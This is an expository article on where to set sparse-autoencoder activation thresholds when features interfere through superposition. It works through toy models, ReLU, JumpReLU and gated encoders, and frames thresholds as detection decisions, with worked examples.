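# Where to set a sparse autoencoder's activation threshold when features interfere

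## Weak feature or interference: the decision a threshold makes

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. At any layer, the larger network's activity on one input is a list of numbers, often a few thousand entries long, called the activation vector. Researchers hope to find features in it, which are properties of the input, such as that the text is a recipe or that the current word is a surname. For each feature it tracks, the sparse autoencoder computes one number from the activation vector and counts the feature as present if that number is above a threshold and absent if it is below.

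Large networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, so the number a sparse autoencoder computes for one feature probably depends on other features too. This would make the threshold harder to set, because a small positive number could come from a weak trace of the feature itself or entirely from other features.

### Features as directions

The usual starting point is that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, call a representation linear when this holds. If feature i has direction wᵢ and is active with strength fᵢ, the activation vector is a weighted sum:

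a = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Only this last step is linear. The features can be complicated functions of the input, and Elhage and colleagues concede that a satisfactory definition of "feature" is hard to find.

A space with m dimensions can hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that stores more than m features in it must let some of their directions overlap. This is called superposition. For directions of length one, the dot product wᵢ·wⱼ measures the overlap. It is 0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical ones, and negative for directions that point partly against each other. Some definitions of superposition are stricter. For example, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also requires that a single decoding procedure can recover the strength of every feature to within a stated tolerance.

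Features that overlap interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues write that "one feature activating looks like other features slightly activating". A network can tolerate this if its features are sparse, meaning that each is active on only a small share of inputs, because two features that are seldom active together seldom disturb each other.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has a layer of hidden units, its latents, and researchers hope that each latent will come to stand for one feature. It works in two halves. The encoder computes a reading for each latent i (papers usually say "pre-activation") from a direction eᵢ and a bias bᵢ, both of which it learns in training:

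zᵢ = eᵢ·a + bᵢ

An activation function then turns the reading zᵢ into the latent's output gᵢ. The decoder has its own learned direction dᵢ for each latent and a constant vector c, and it rebuilds the activation vector from the outputs:

â = g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + c

A latent fires on an input when its output is above zero, so the activation function decides which latents fire. The older choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

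ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Its threshold sits permanently at zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, replaced it with JumpReLU, which gives each latent a positive threshold θ of its own:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

The difference between ReLU and JumpReLU matters when a latent has small positive readings that should be zero. Suppose its readings are 0.25 and 1, and the first is spurious. Lowering a ReLU latent's bias by 0.3 during training removes the spurious reading, but it also reduces the correct one from 1 to 0.7. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of θ = 0.3 sets the first to 0 and leaves the second at 1. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe the threshold as separating deciding whether a feature is active from estimating how strongly it is active.

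Training uses no labels. It minimises a loss with two main terms, here in the general form that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, also give:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λS

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation vector and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty S, which discourages solutions in which many latents fire at once. S can be the sum of the latents' outputs (an L1 penalty), which grows with both the number of latents that fire and how strongly they fire. It can also be a count of the latents that fire (an L0 penalty), in which case the sparsity coefficient λ is the amount each firing latent adds to the loss. The average number of latents that fire per input is the autoencoder's L0, the standard measure of how sparse it is.

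### One reading, two causes

Suppose training has gone perfectly, so that each encoder direction eᵢ equals the true feature direction wᵢ, with length one and no bias. Substituting the weighted sum for a gives

zᵢ = fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ, with the sum over all features j other than i.

The first term is the feature's own strength and the sum is the interference. Only features active on the input contribute to the sum, so interference tends to grow with their number. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses this expression to show that reading off features stays hard even if you know every direction exactly.

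The version that Shi and colleagues give allows for real encoders, where the encoder direction may differ from the feature direction. The structure stays the same, but the feature's own strength is multiplied by eᵢ·wᵢ, the overlaps become eᵢ·wⱼ, and a residual term covers the part of the activation that no feature accounts for.

Two features, A and B, are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose they have an overlap of 0.25, and consider the latent for A on two inputs where all the network's other features are absent.

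- On one input, A is weakly active with strength 0.25 and B is absent. The reading is 0.25 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.25.
- On the other, A is absent and B is fully active with strength 1. The reading is 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25.

The latent's output depends only on this number, so the output must be the same for both inputs. If the threshold is below 0.25, the latent fires on both, which is wrong for the second input. If the threshold is above 0.25, it fires on neither, which is wrong for the first.

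Interference can also hide a feature. If the overlap is −0.25, then when A is active at strength 0.25 and B at strength 1, the reading for A is exactly zero. In the extreme case Shi and colleagues describe, a network stores two features in one dimension by pointing them in opposite directions. When both are active at equal strength, they cancel, and the result is the same as for an empty input.

### False positives and misses

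Radar engineers worked on the same problem. A receiver picks up only noise if the sky is empty, and noise plus a reflected pulse if an aircraft is there, and the engineer has to decide between the two from a single measurement. In *Hypothesis Testing*, a chapter of MIT course notes, Oppenheim and Verghese (2010) write the two cases as R = W and R = s + W, where W is the noise and s the pulse. A latent's reading has the same two forms, with interference in place of noise. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, a theoretical study of how networks pack their features, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) divide their model's loss into the same two cases, with interference alone for an inactive feature and strength plus interference for an active one.

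A latent's readings over many inputs form two distributions, one for inputs where its feature is present and one for inputs where it is absent. When the feature is absent, the readings typically cluster around zero and spread to both sides, because interference from other features can be positive or negative. When it is present, the readings cluster higher, and they spread further if the feature's strength varies. If the two distributions overlap, no threshold can separate them without error.

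The two kinds of error are false positives, where a latent fires when its feature is absent, and misses, where it stays at zero when its feature is present. Raising the threshold removes false positives but adds misses, and lowering it does the reverse.

Recall is the share of a feature's appearances that the latent detects, and precision is the share of the latent's firings that are correct. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hypothesis testing* (2018), a set of lecture slides, matches these to terms from radar and medicine. Recall is the probability of detection in radar and the sensitivity of a clinical test, and precision is the test's positive predictive value. A feature's firing rate p, the share of inputs on which it is active, corresponds to the prevalence of a disease.

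Precision is easy to confuse with the false positive rate F, which is the share of feature-absent inputs on which the latent fires. The two have different denominators, and the firing rate connects them. With R for recall,

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

A latent that fires on 95% of the inputs where its feature is active and on 1% of the others has a precision of about 91% if the feature is active on a tenth of all inputs. If the feature is active on only one input in a thousand, precision drops to about 9%, although the latent is no worse at telling presence from absence. Oppenheim and Verghese make the same point about accurate tests for rare diseases.

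Computing any of these quantities requires knowing which features were present. Nobody knows this for a real language model, so researchers use synthetic data built from known features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair each latent with the feature whose direction is closest to the latent's decoder direction, treat the latent as a yes-or-no classifier of that feature, and average precision and recall over all latents.

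### Why a rare feature needs stronger evidence

Suppose the aim is to make as few errors as possible, with a miss and a false positive counting the same. The best decision for each reading r is then whichever answer is more probable given r. By Bayes' rule this comes down to a comparison of two numbers. Write h₁(r) for the density of readings when the feature is present and h₀(r) for the density when it is absent. The likelihood-ratio rule is to declare the feature present when

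h₁(r) / h₀(r) > (1 − p) / p

The left side measures how much more common such a reading is with the feature than without it. The right side is the odds that the feature is absent before we consider the reading. For a feature active on half of all inputs, these odds are even, so any reading more common with the feature than without it is enough to call the feature present. For a feature active on one input in a thousand, the odds are 999 to 1. A reading a hundred times more common with this feature than without it is still about ten times more likely to be a false positive than a correct detection, because inputs without the feature are so much more numerous.

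In the simplest case the rule becomes a threshold on the reading itself. If the feature always has strength s when present, and interference follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ, then

θ = s/2 + (σ²/s) ln((1 − p)/p)

Oppenheim and Verghese derive this for σ = 1. The first term is the midpoint between the two clusters, and the second raises the threshold as the feature gets rarer or the interference gets larger. The table applies the formula to a feature with s = 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.001, over a million inputs, a thousand of which contain the feature.

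| Threshold | Misses | False positives | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (halfway) | 23 | about 22,700 | 98% | 4% |
| 0.93 (likelihood-ratio rule) | 392 | 97 | 61% | 86% |

The rule misses more than a third of the feature's appearances but reduces total errors from roughly 22,750 to fewer than 500. Whether this tradeoff is acceptable depends on what the latent is needed for.

Vafaii and colleagues use a closely related condition in a sparse-coding model that treats each feature as either on or off. The model first subtracts the interference it expects from the other features. It then switches a feature on only if the remaining evidence exceeds a threshold proportional to ln((1 − π)/π), where π is the feature's prior probability of being on.

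The formula for θ depends on assumptions that may not hold in a language model. Features probably vary in strength, and interference can be mistaken for a feature that is weakly present. Oppenheim and Verghese also point out that for distributions of other shapes, the likelihood-ratio rule may not reduce to a single threshold on the reading. A latent with one threshold can then only approximate the rule.

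### What "optimal" can mean

The two kinds of error need not count equally. If a false positive is given more weight than a miss, the right side of the likelihood-ratio rule is multiplied by the ratio of the two weights, which raises the threshold. Neyman–Pearson detection instead caps the false positive rate and detects as many of the feature's appearances as the cap allows, which does not require knowing p. Both methods still compare likelihoods and change only the threshold.

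A sparse autoencoder's loss is even less like an error count, because reconstruction error is squared. In the simplest case, missing a feature of strength 3 adds 9 to the error, while missing one of strength 0.1 adds 0.01. An error count would go up by one in either case. A threshold that minimises reconstruction error can therefore miss more weak features than one that minimises classification errors.

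Whether a false positive adds error also depends on what the autoencoder has to reconstruct. In a toy model like that of Guo and colleagues, the target is the list of true feature strengths, so any output that interference causes on an inactive feature counts as error. A sparse autoencoder's target is the activation vector, and a false positive can bring the reconstruction closer to it. In the earlier example, A is absent, B is active at strength 1, and the reading on A's latent is 0.25. If another latent already reproduces B exactly, a firing of A's latent raises the squared error from 0 to 0.0625. If no latent represents B, the same firing lowers the error from 1 to 0.9375, because A's direction points slightly towards B's. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that autoencoders for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features, so the second case may well be common.

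Adding an L0 penalty with λ = 0.1 changes the answer again. Firing A's latent reduces the reconstruction error by 0.0625 but adds a penalty of 0.1, so the total loss is lower if the latent stays off. The same is true when A is truly present at strength 0.25 and B is absent. The penalty suppresses both the false positive and the weak but real feature, because the loss does not depend on which features were present.

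## 2022: a negative bias as the first filter for interference

The first filter for interference was a negative bias, a constant that lowers each reading before ReLU. It comes from the toy model that Elhage and colleagues published in September 2022, in which very small networks learn to store and recover artificial features. Because the researchers generate the features, they know exactly how much of each reading is interference. The bias removes small amounts of interference, but it also weakens correct outputs and can fail when several features are active at once.

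### The toy model

Each input is a list of n feature strengths. A strength fᵢ is nonzero with probability p, the feature's firing rate, and then takes a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The network has only m hidden dimensions, fewer than the number of features. It first compresses the strengths into a hidden vector a, the weighted sum of feature directions introduced earlier, and then tries to recover each strength from it:

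gᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·a + bᵢ)

If the directions wᵢ are the columns of a matrix W, the whole network is ReLU(WᵀWf + b). Training adjusts the directions and biases to minimise the weighted squared error, the sum of Iᵢ(fᵢ − gᵢ)² over all features. The researchers choose the weights Iᵢ to make some features more important than others. In the calculations below, every weight is 1.

The reading inside the ReLU is again the feature's own strength plus interference, but now a bias is added. The directions can also have any length, so the strength fᵢ is multiplied by ‖wᵢ‖² in the reading.

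The recovery step has the same form as the encoder of a ReLU sparse autoencoder, but the toy model's task is easier because training can move the feature directions to reduce interference. A sparse autoencoder has to work with directions that are already fixed and unknown. Elhage and colleagues proposed searching for such directions in trained networks as one way of dealing with superposition. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture followed up by testing a sparse autoencoder on artificial features.

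### What ReLU and the bias remove

Without the ReLU, any overlap between two features, positive or negative, adds to the loss because the error is squared. Elhage and colleagues explain that this linear network never gains by representing more features than its m dimensions. It keeps the m most important features and drops the rest.

The ReLU changes this. When feature i is active at strength 1 and all others are absent, the loss is

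(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)²

The first term is the error on the active feature, and the second sums the false outputs on the others. If an overlap wᵢ·wⱼ is negative and the bias is zero, ReLU sets the false output to zero, so negative interference adds nothing to the loss. With zero bias, an overlap of +0.1 would add 0.01, but a bias of −0.1 reduces that output to zero too, so small positive interference also adds nothing.

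The bias also appears in the first term, where it lowers the output of the active feature. Shi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between removing interference and preserving active signals. The best balance depends on how often and how strongly features are active.

Some biases in the toy model do not filter interference. If the network does not represent a feature, its best output is the feature's average strength on every input, which requires a positive bias. In experiments with 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, Elhage and colleagues saw negative biases at high sparsity, where positive interference also appeared.

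### Why sparsity makes overlap worthwhile

Negative interference is harmless only while a single feature is active. When two or more are active, it can reduce the reading of a feature that is present. How much this matters depends on how often features fire. With five independent features that are each active on 5% of inputs, about 77% of inputs have no active features, and 90% of the rest have exactly one. If each feature is instead active on half of all inputs, only 16% of the inputs with any active features have exactly one.

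The smallest example is the opposite pair mentioned earlier, with two features in one dimension. Shi and colleagues calculate its error when each feature is either fully on, with probability p, or off. Errors occur only when both are on, which happens with probability p². Both outputs are then wrong, so the average squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always reporting the other as absent gives an error of p, so sharing the dimension is better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.02 for sharing the dimension and 0.1 for dropping a feature.

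This result requires the nonlinearity. Shi and colleagues show that, in the same arrangement, the best linear decoder leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, no matter how sparse the features are.

Training finds similar solutions. Elhage and colleagues gave a network with two hidden dimensions five features of differing importance:

- When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three.
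- When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four features as two opposite pairs.
- When each was absent from 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

In larger networks, with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, many features formed small groups, and features in different groups did not interfere with each other. These groups included triangles and pentagons. Both shapes lie in a plane, so their features share two dimensions, and each feature gets two thirds of a dimension in a triangle and two fifths in a pentagon.

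Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced many of the basic results. The exact shapes may matter less for real networks, and Elhage and colleagues suspected they were partly a peculiarity of the toy model. The shapes are still useful here because they are small enough to calculate by hand. Except where a source is named, the numbers below are illustrative arithmetic.

### Three directions at 120 degrees

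Three directions of length one, spaced evenly in a plane, are 120 degrees apart. Each pair has an overlap of cos 120° = −0.5. If only feature A is active, at strength 1, the readings for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU removes both negative readings, so the outputs are exactly right without a bias. Shi and colleagues point out that this works for any strength of A.

When A and B are both active at strength 1, each reduces the other's output by 0.5, so the outputs are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The right features are detected, but at half their strength. If A stays at 1 and B drops to 0.5, A's output is 0.75 and B's is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so B disappears. The weaker feature disappears whenever it is at most half as strong as the other. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this happens for half of all inputs with two active features.

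If all three are active at equal strength, their directions cancel and the hidden vector is zero, as it is for an empty input. Shi and colleagues note that no decoder can distinguish these two inputs.

A triangle produces misses but never false positives, because interference on an absent feature can only be negative. A negative bias would therefore only add to the misses.

### Five directions at 72 degrees

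A fifth direction in a plane makes some positive interference unavoidable, because at least two of the five must be within 72 degrees of each other, and any angle below 90 degrees gives a positive overlap. If the five directions have length one and form a regular pentagon, each feature has an overlap of cos 72° = 0.309 with each of its two neighbours and −0.809 with each of the two features further away.

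When one feature is active at strength 1, ReLU removes the two negative readings but leaves a false output of 0.309 on each neighbour. A bias of −0.309 reduces these false outputs to zero. It also reduces the correct output from 1 to 0.691, and to zero whenever the feature's strength is below 0.309. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this happens in 31% of the feature's activations.

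A JumpReLU threshold of 0.309 with no bias misses the same 31% because it sets the same readings to zero. But it leaves a correct reading of 1 unchanged, while a negative bias also shrinks the readings it keeps.

The toy model can partly compensate by making its directions longer. Elhage and colleagues found that the trained pentagons combined a slight negative bias with longer directions. For example, a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.447 remove the false outputs on both neighbours and return a feature at 1 as exactly 1. But the correction is exact only at that strength. A feature at 0.5 comes out at 0.28, and anything below 0.309 still comes out at 0.

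Training leads to a different compromise. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives an exact formula for the loss when only one feature is active at a time. For the pentagon, the loss has a stationary point, where its gradient is zero, at a length of about 1.170 and a bias of −0.282. This bias is too small to remove all the interference, so both neighbours still fire falsely when the active feature's strength is above about 0.67.

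The table compares these options for inputs with one active feature. The two output columns are for a feature at strength 1, and the last two columns average over strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Filter | Correct output | False output on each neighbour | Firings missed | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.309 | 0% | 0.064 |
| Bias −0.309 | 0.691 | 0 | 31% | 0.076 |
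| Bias −0.447, length 1.20 | 1 | 0 | 31% | 0.032 |
| Bias −0.282, length 1.17 (Chen and colleagues) | 1.09 | 0.14 | 21% | 0.016 |
| Threshold 0.309, no bias | 1 | 0 | 31% | 0.010 |

With directions of length one, a bias large enough to remove all the interference is worse than no filter, because shrinking the correct outputs adds more error than the false outputs did. Chen and colleagues found a solution with about a quarter of the unfiltered error, which it achieves by letting some false positives through. The threshold has even lower squared error, but it misses more weak firings.

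### When two features are active

All the figures in the table assume that only one feature is active at a time. Suppose the pentagon's features are labeled A to E in order around the circle, and A and C are both active at strength 1. B lies between them and is absent, but it receives 0.309 from each, so its reading is 0.618, well above the threshold of 0.309. A and C also interfere with each other, which lowers each of their readings to 1 − 0.809 = 0.191, below the threshold. The network therefore detects only B and misses both features that are present.

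A better threshold cannot fix this case. The directions of A and C add up to exactly 0.618 times the direction of B, so the hidden vector is the same as if B alone were active at strength 0.618. Raising the threshold to 0.618 would remove the false positive, but it would still leave A and C undetected and would miss 62% of B's real firings on inputs where B is the only active feature.

Two neighbouring features cause less trouble. If A and B are both active at strength 1, each has a reading of 1.309 and the other three readings are negative. The network detects the right two features and only overestimates their strength.

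A pentagon of five features has ten possible pairs, of which five are neighbours and five are not. When each feature is active on 5% of inputs, just under 5% of the non-empty inputs have exactly two active features that are not neighbours. At a firing rate of 20%, the share is about 15%. A filter that works well for sparse features can therefore become much less reliable as the features fire more often, even though their directions stay the same.

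In a plane, interference is limited because each feature in the pentagon has only two neighbours with a positive overlap. In a space with more dimensions, a feature can have many more. Three active neighbours, each with an overlap of 0.309, would produce a reading of 0.927 on an absent feature, almost as high as if that feature were present at full strength. Each additional active feature with a positive overlap raises the level that a bias or threshold has to exceed.

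This is the worst case, since a large network would usually have overlaps of both signs that partly cancel. *The Persian Rug* (Aditya Cowsik, Kfir Dolev and Alex Infanger, 2025) solved the toy model approximately for large numbers of features and dimensions, where the combined interference can be treated statistically. Guo and colleagues later did the same.

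## 2023 to April 2024: noisy weak activations and the gated encoder

Researchers can calculate how much of each reading is interference in a toy model, but not in a language model. Early work on sparse autoencoders found, however, that latents that responded to one clear property when they fired strongly often responded to other things when they fired weakly, which is a likely symptom of interference.

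The gated encoder of April 2024 can set a latent's weak readings to zero without shrinking its strong ones. The paper that introduced it also contains the first explicit model of a threshold chosen to filter out interference. That model shows clearly why a jump in activation at the threshold helps, but its numbers do not apply to rare features.

### A latent for Arabic script

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on a very small, single-layer language model. The autoencoder they studied most closely has 4,096 latents, one of which responds to text in Arabic script. This latent is unusually easy to check because a simple program can label Arabic text using the known ranges its characters occupy in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters.

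The researchers scored each token (a word or piece of a word) by how much more probable it is in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole. They compared these scores with the latent's activations, meaning its outputs when it fires. The last column of the table, added here, gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common such an activation is on Arabic tokens than on other tokens. It follows from the researchers' percentages by Bayes' rule.

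| Tokens | Share in Arabic script | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All training tokens | 0.13% | – |
| Latent barely active | 25% | about 260 |
| Latent active at any level | 81% | about 3,300 |
| Activation above 5 | 98% | about 38,000 |

Even the weakest activations are strong evidence for Arabic script, with a likelihood ratio of 260. But the odds against a random token being Arabic are about 770 to 1, so the odds are still about 3 to 1 that a token with such a weak activation isn't Arabic. If the scores are right, the threshold with the fewest errors is above these weakest activations. A ReLU latent can only raise its threshold to that level by lowering its bias, which also shrinks its correct outputs.

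A higher threshold would make the latent miss more Arabic text, and it already misses some. In a random sample, it stayed at zero on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". A different Arabic latent fired on exactly those examples, so at least some of the misses occur because Arabic text is split across several latents. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's activations and the Arabic score was 0.74.

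Other latents had similar problems at low activations. A Hebrew latent fired weakly on other non-Latin scripts. For a DNA latent, all ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA, but many weaker activations were on text that the DNA score did not classify as DNA. However, some apparent false positives are labelling errors. When Bricken and colleagues read a sample of the disagreements, all but two were DNA in a form the score missed, such as letters separated by spaces.

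These latents were hand-picked because they are easy to test. To cover a broader sample, one of the researchers rated 412 activation ranges from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. A latent's higher activation ranges were more consistent with its overall interpretation than its lower ones.

### What weak activations could mean

Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, a dissertation that reprints the 2023 study, lists three possible explanations for the weak activations on text that is not Arabic:

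- The score may be wrong. Spaces and punctuation in an Arabic passage belong to other Unicode ranges, so the score counts them as non-Arabic.
- The language model may be unsure. If a feature's strength reflects how confident the model is that a property is present, weak activations should sometimes be wrong.
- The autoencoder may have too few latents. Features without a latent of their own could then appear as weak activations on many other latents.

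Bricken and colleagues also mention that a latent's direction may be at a slight angle to that of the feature it should represent. The latent would then respond to other features that a latent with the correct direction would not.

Missing latents and tilted directions both produce interference, but a weak activation can also come from the language model's uncertainty. The network then does represent "Arabic" weakly, so the latent's activation matches the network's state even though the text is in another script. A test against the text counts this activation as a false positive, and a higher threshold would remove it along with the interference.

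The 2023 data are not enough to determine how much each explanation contributes. One clue comes from a second language model, which the researchers trained on the same data from a different random start. Its autoencoder also had an Arabic latent, which was more specific to Arabic than the first at activations between 0 and 1. So the noise is not simply a property of Arabic text or of the score. But both the model and the autoencoder had changed, and either could explain the difference.

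Later studies suggest that weak activations are a mixture of signal and noise. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used autoencoders that keep only the 32 strongest activations on each input. They showed an evaluator five snippets of text, four of which activated a latent at a similar level, and asked which was the odd one out. Accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest tenth of activations than for the weakest, but even for the weakest it was well above the 20% expected from guessing. For the most interpretable latents, accuracy stayed above 75% at low activation levels.

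A weak activation can also reflect a broader version of the same idea. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a latent that activates most strongly on nuclear weapons also activates weakly on international conflict in general. It is hard to tell whether the weak activations are interference from a separate "conflict" feature or a weak form of the original feature.

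Removing the difference between weak and strong activations does not solve the problem. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) forced every output to be either 0 or 1. The average latent became easier to interpret, but reconstruction got worse and some latents with no clear meaning began to fire very often, in one case on more than half of all tokens. When the researchers weighted latents by how often they fire, the ordinary continuous versions scored slightly better. They suspect that the information once held in weak activations had moved into these frequent latents.

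### The gated encoder

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) mainly addresses a different defect, called shrinkage. An L1 penalty grows with the size of every output, so training makes the outputs too small. If a single latent should output x, training minimises (x − g)² + λg over its actual output g, which gives g = x − λ/2. With x = 1 and λ = 1, the latent outputs one half. This error does not make the autoencoder sparser, because the latent fires either way.

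The L1 penalty also does little to prevent weak false positives. A spurious output of 0.01 adds only 0.01λ to the loss, but it adds as much to the L0 as a spurious output of 10.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that the encoder has two jobs, detecting which features are active and estimating how strong they are, and that only detection needs the penalty. They therefore gave each latent two readings:

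gate: uᵢ = eᵢ·a + bᵢ

magnitude: zᵢ = ρᵢ(eᵢ·a) + b′ᵢ

The latent's output is ReLU(zᵢ) if uᵢ is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Both zᵢ and uᵢ use the same direction eᵢ but have separate biases, and the positive factor ρᵢ lets them differ in scale.

The gate is difficult to train because it is either open or closed. A small change in its bias usually changes nothing, so the reconstruction error gives no signal about which way to move it. The loss for the gated encoder therefore has three terms:

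loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ ReLU(uᵢ) + ‖a − â′‖²

The first term in the loss is the usual reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the positive part of the gate readings, so it does not directly shrink the magnitude estimates. On its own, this penalty would close every gate. The third term prevents this by penalizing the error in a second reconstruction, â′, which the decoder builds from the positive gate readings. This term treats the decoder as fixed so that the shrunken gate readings do not distort the directions the decoder learns.

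The gate's bias learns only from the second and third terms, which together are the loss of an ordinary ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty, except that the decoder is fixed. The old trade-off between reconstruction and L1 therefore still determines when a gated latent starts to fire, while gating improves what the latent outputs once it does.

### Why shared directions make it a JumpReLU

Because the two readings share a direction, one can be written in terms of the other. The gate opens when eᵢ·a is above −bᵢ. Multiplying both sides by ρᵢ and adding b′ᵢ turns this into a condition on the magnitude reading:

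zᵢ > b′ᵢ − ρᵢbᵢ

The right side is constant for each latent, so it is the threshold θᵢ of a JumpReLU. If θᵢ is negative, the latent behaves like a plain ReLU. For example, with ρ = 1, a gate bias of −0.3 and a magnitude bias of 0, the threshold is 0.3.

If the gate and magnitude readings had unrelated directions, the gate could open for one input and stay closed for another with the same magnitude reading, so no single threshold would describe the latent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this more flexible version on a one-layer model, where it performed slightly worse despite having more parameters.

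N. Benjamin Erichson and colleagues proposed JumpReLU in 2019 as a defence against inputs designed to fool a network. Glen Taggart independently tried a similar activation function in sparse autoencoders at about the same time as the gated encoder appeared.

### Results on language models

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated and ReLU autoencoders on three language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They gave the ReLU versions 50% more latents to make up for the extra compute needed to train the gate. To measure quality, they replaced the language model's activation vectors with each autoencoder's reconstructions and checked how well the model still predicted text. A score of 100% means predictions were as good as with the original vectors, and 0% means they were no better than with the vectors set to zero.

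Gated autoencoders largely eliminated shrinkage and typically needed about half as many firing latents as ReLU autoencoders for comparable quality. At layer 20 of Google's Gemma-7B, for example, one gated autoencoder scored 97.7% with an L0 of 15.6, while a ReLU autoencoder scored 97.2% with an L0 of 27.8.

It is less clear whether the gate cleaned up weak activations. Blinded raters found gated latents slightly more interpretable, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.06). They were also asked to explain the strongest activations in particular, so their ratings provide little evidence about the weak ones.

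Correcting the size of the outputs doesn't account for the whole gain either. When the researchers kept a trained ReLU autoencoder's directions fixed and added only a new scale and shift for the magnitudes, shrinkage went away but most of the performance gap remained. They concluded that gated training also finds better directions, but conceded that deleting a ReLU autoencoder's many weak activations after training might close some of the gap.

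### A model with two bell curves

In an appendix, Neel Nanda, a coauthor, uses a simple model to explain the advantage of a jump. The model has one feature and one fixed encoder direction, and r is the projection of the activation vector onto that direction. When the feature is off, r follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The spread represents interference from other active features. When the feature is on, r follows a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The feature is on half the time.

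The aim is to reproduce r when the feature is on and to output zero when it is off. A ReLU latent with threshold t and scale m outputs m(r − t) when r is above t. The threshold therefore does two things: it decides when the latent fires, and it is the point from which the latent measures strength. This leads to a conflict:

- With t = 0 and m = 1, every positive reading comes out unchanged, but the latent also fires on half of the inputs where the feature is off.
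- With t = 1, the latent avoids most of these false positives, but it now measures strength from 1. Doubling the scale corrects a reading of 2, but 1.5 comes out as 1 and 2.5 comes out as 3.

A JumpReLU latent can fire above 1 and still measure strength from 0, so every reading above 1 comes out unchanged. The difference is large. On inputs where the feature is on, the average squared error is about 0.23 for the ReLU with t = 1 and m = 2, and 0.016 for the JumpReLU. Choosing the best scale for the ReLU, about 1.8, only reduces its error to 0.19. (These and the following figures are calculations from the model's two curves, except where the text says otherwise.)

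The model may also explain why weak activations are noisy. Rajamanoharan and colleagues speculate that a ReLU autoencoder ends up with a low threshold because a higher one would distort strong readings, while small false outputs add little to the L1 penalty. If the threshold is t = 0.5, only about 2.5% of readings just above it come from inputs where the feature is on, compared with 94% of readings near 2. In the Arabic latent, too, weak activations are mostly wrong and strong ones mostly right.

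### How good is a threshold of 1?

A threshold of 1 gives false positives on 15.9% of the inputs where the feature is off and misses 2.3% of those where it is on. This threshold is slightly too low if both errors count equally, because a reading of exactly 1 comes from an active feature only 31% of the time. The two states become equally likely at about 1.17. Moving the threshold there lowers the total error rate from 9.1% to 8.5%, a difference too small to matter. The paper says its numbers are for teaching and probably not optimal.

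The firing rate matters far more. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that real features probably fire on much less than 50% of inputs, but they expect that assuming 50% doesn't change much. The argument for a jump indeed holds however often the feature is on, but where the threshold should go depends on the firing rate.

In this model, the strongest possible evidence for the feature is a reading of about 2.67, which is 29 times more common when the feature is on than when it is off. If the feature is active on fewer than about 3.4% of inputs, the odds against it are more than 29 to 1 before any reading. The feature is then more likely to be off than on at every reading, so the latent would make the fewest errors by never firing. For a feature as rare as Arabic script in the 2023 data, even a reading of 2.67 would leave only a 3.6% chance that the feature is on.

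Yet the actual Arabic latent was right 98% of the time when its activation exceeded 5, so its activations must separate the two states much better than the model's do. Its overall precision of 81% at a firing rate of 0.13% also suggests better separation, because it means the latent fired on at most about 0.03% of non-Arabic tokens, compared with 15.9% in the model.

Typical L0 values lead to the same conclusion. The gated autoencoders for Gemma-7B had 131,072 latents. If each fired falsely on 15.9% of inputs, about 20,000 would fire on every token. Most of the trained autoencoders had an L0 between a few and a few hundred. To limit false positives to 100 per token, each latent would need a threshold of about 3.2 standard deviations of interference. In the model, a threshold that high would miss 99% of the feature's appearances.

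### Interference when the feature is on

The model's second weakness is that its "on" curve is narrower than its "off" curve. Other features remain active when this one appears, so their interference should spread the "on" readings too. If that interference is independent of the feature's strength, the "on" curve must be at least as wide as the "off" curve.

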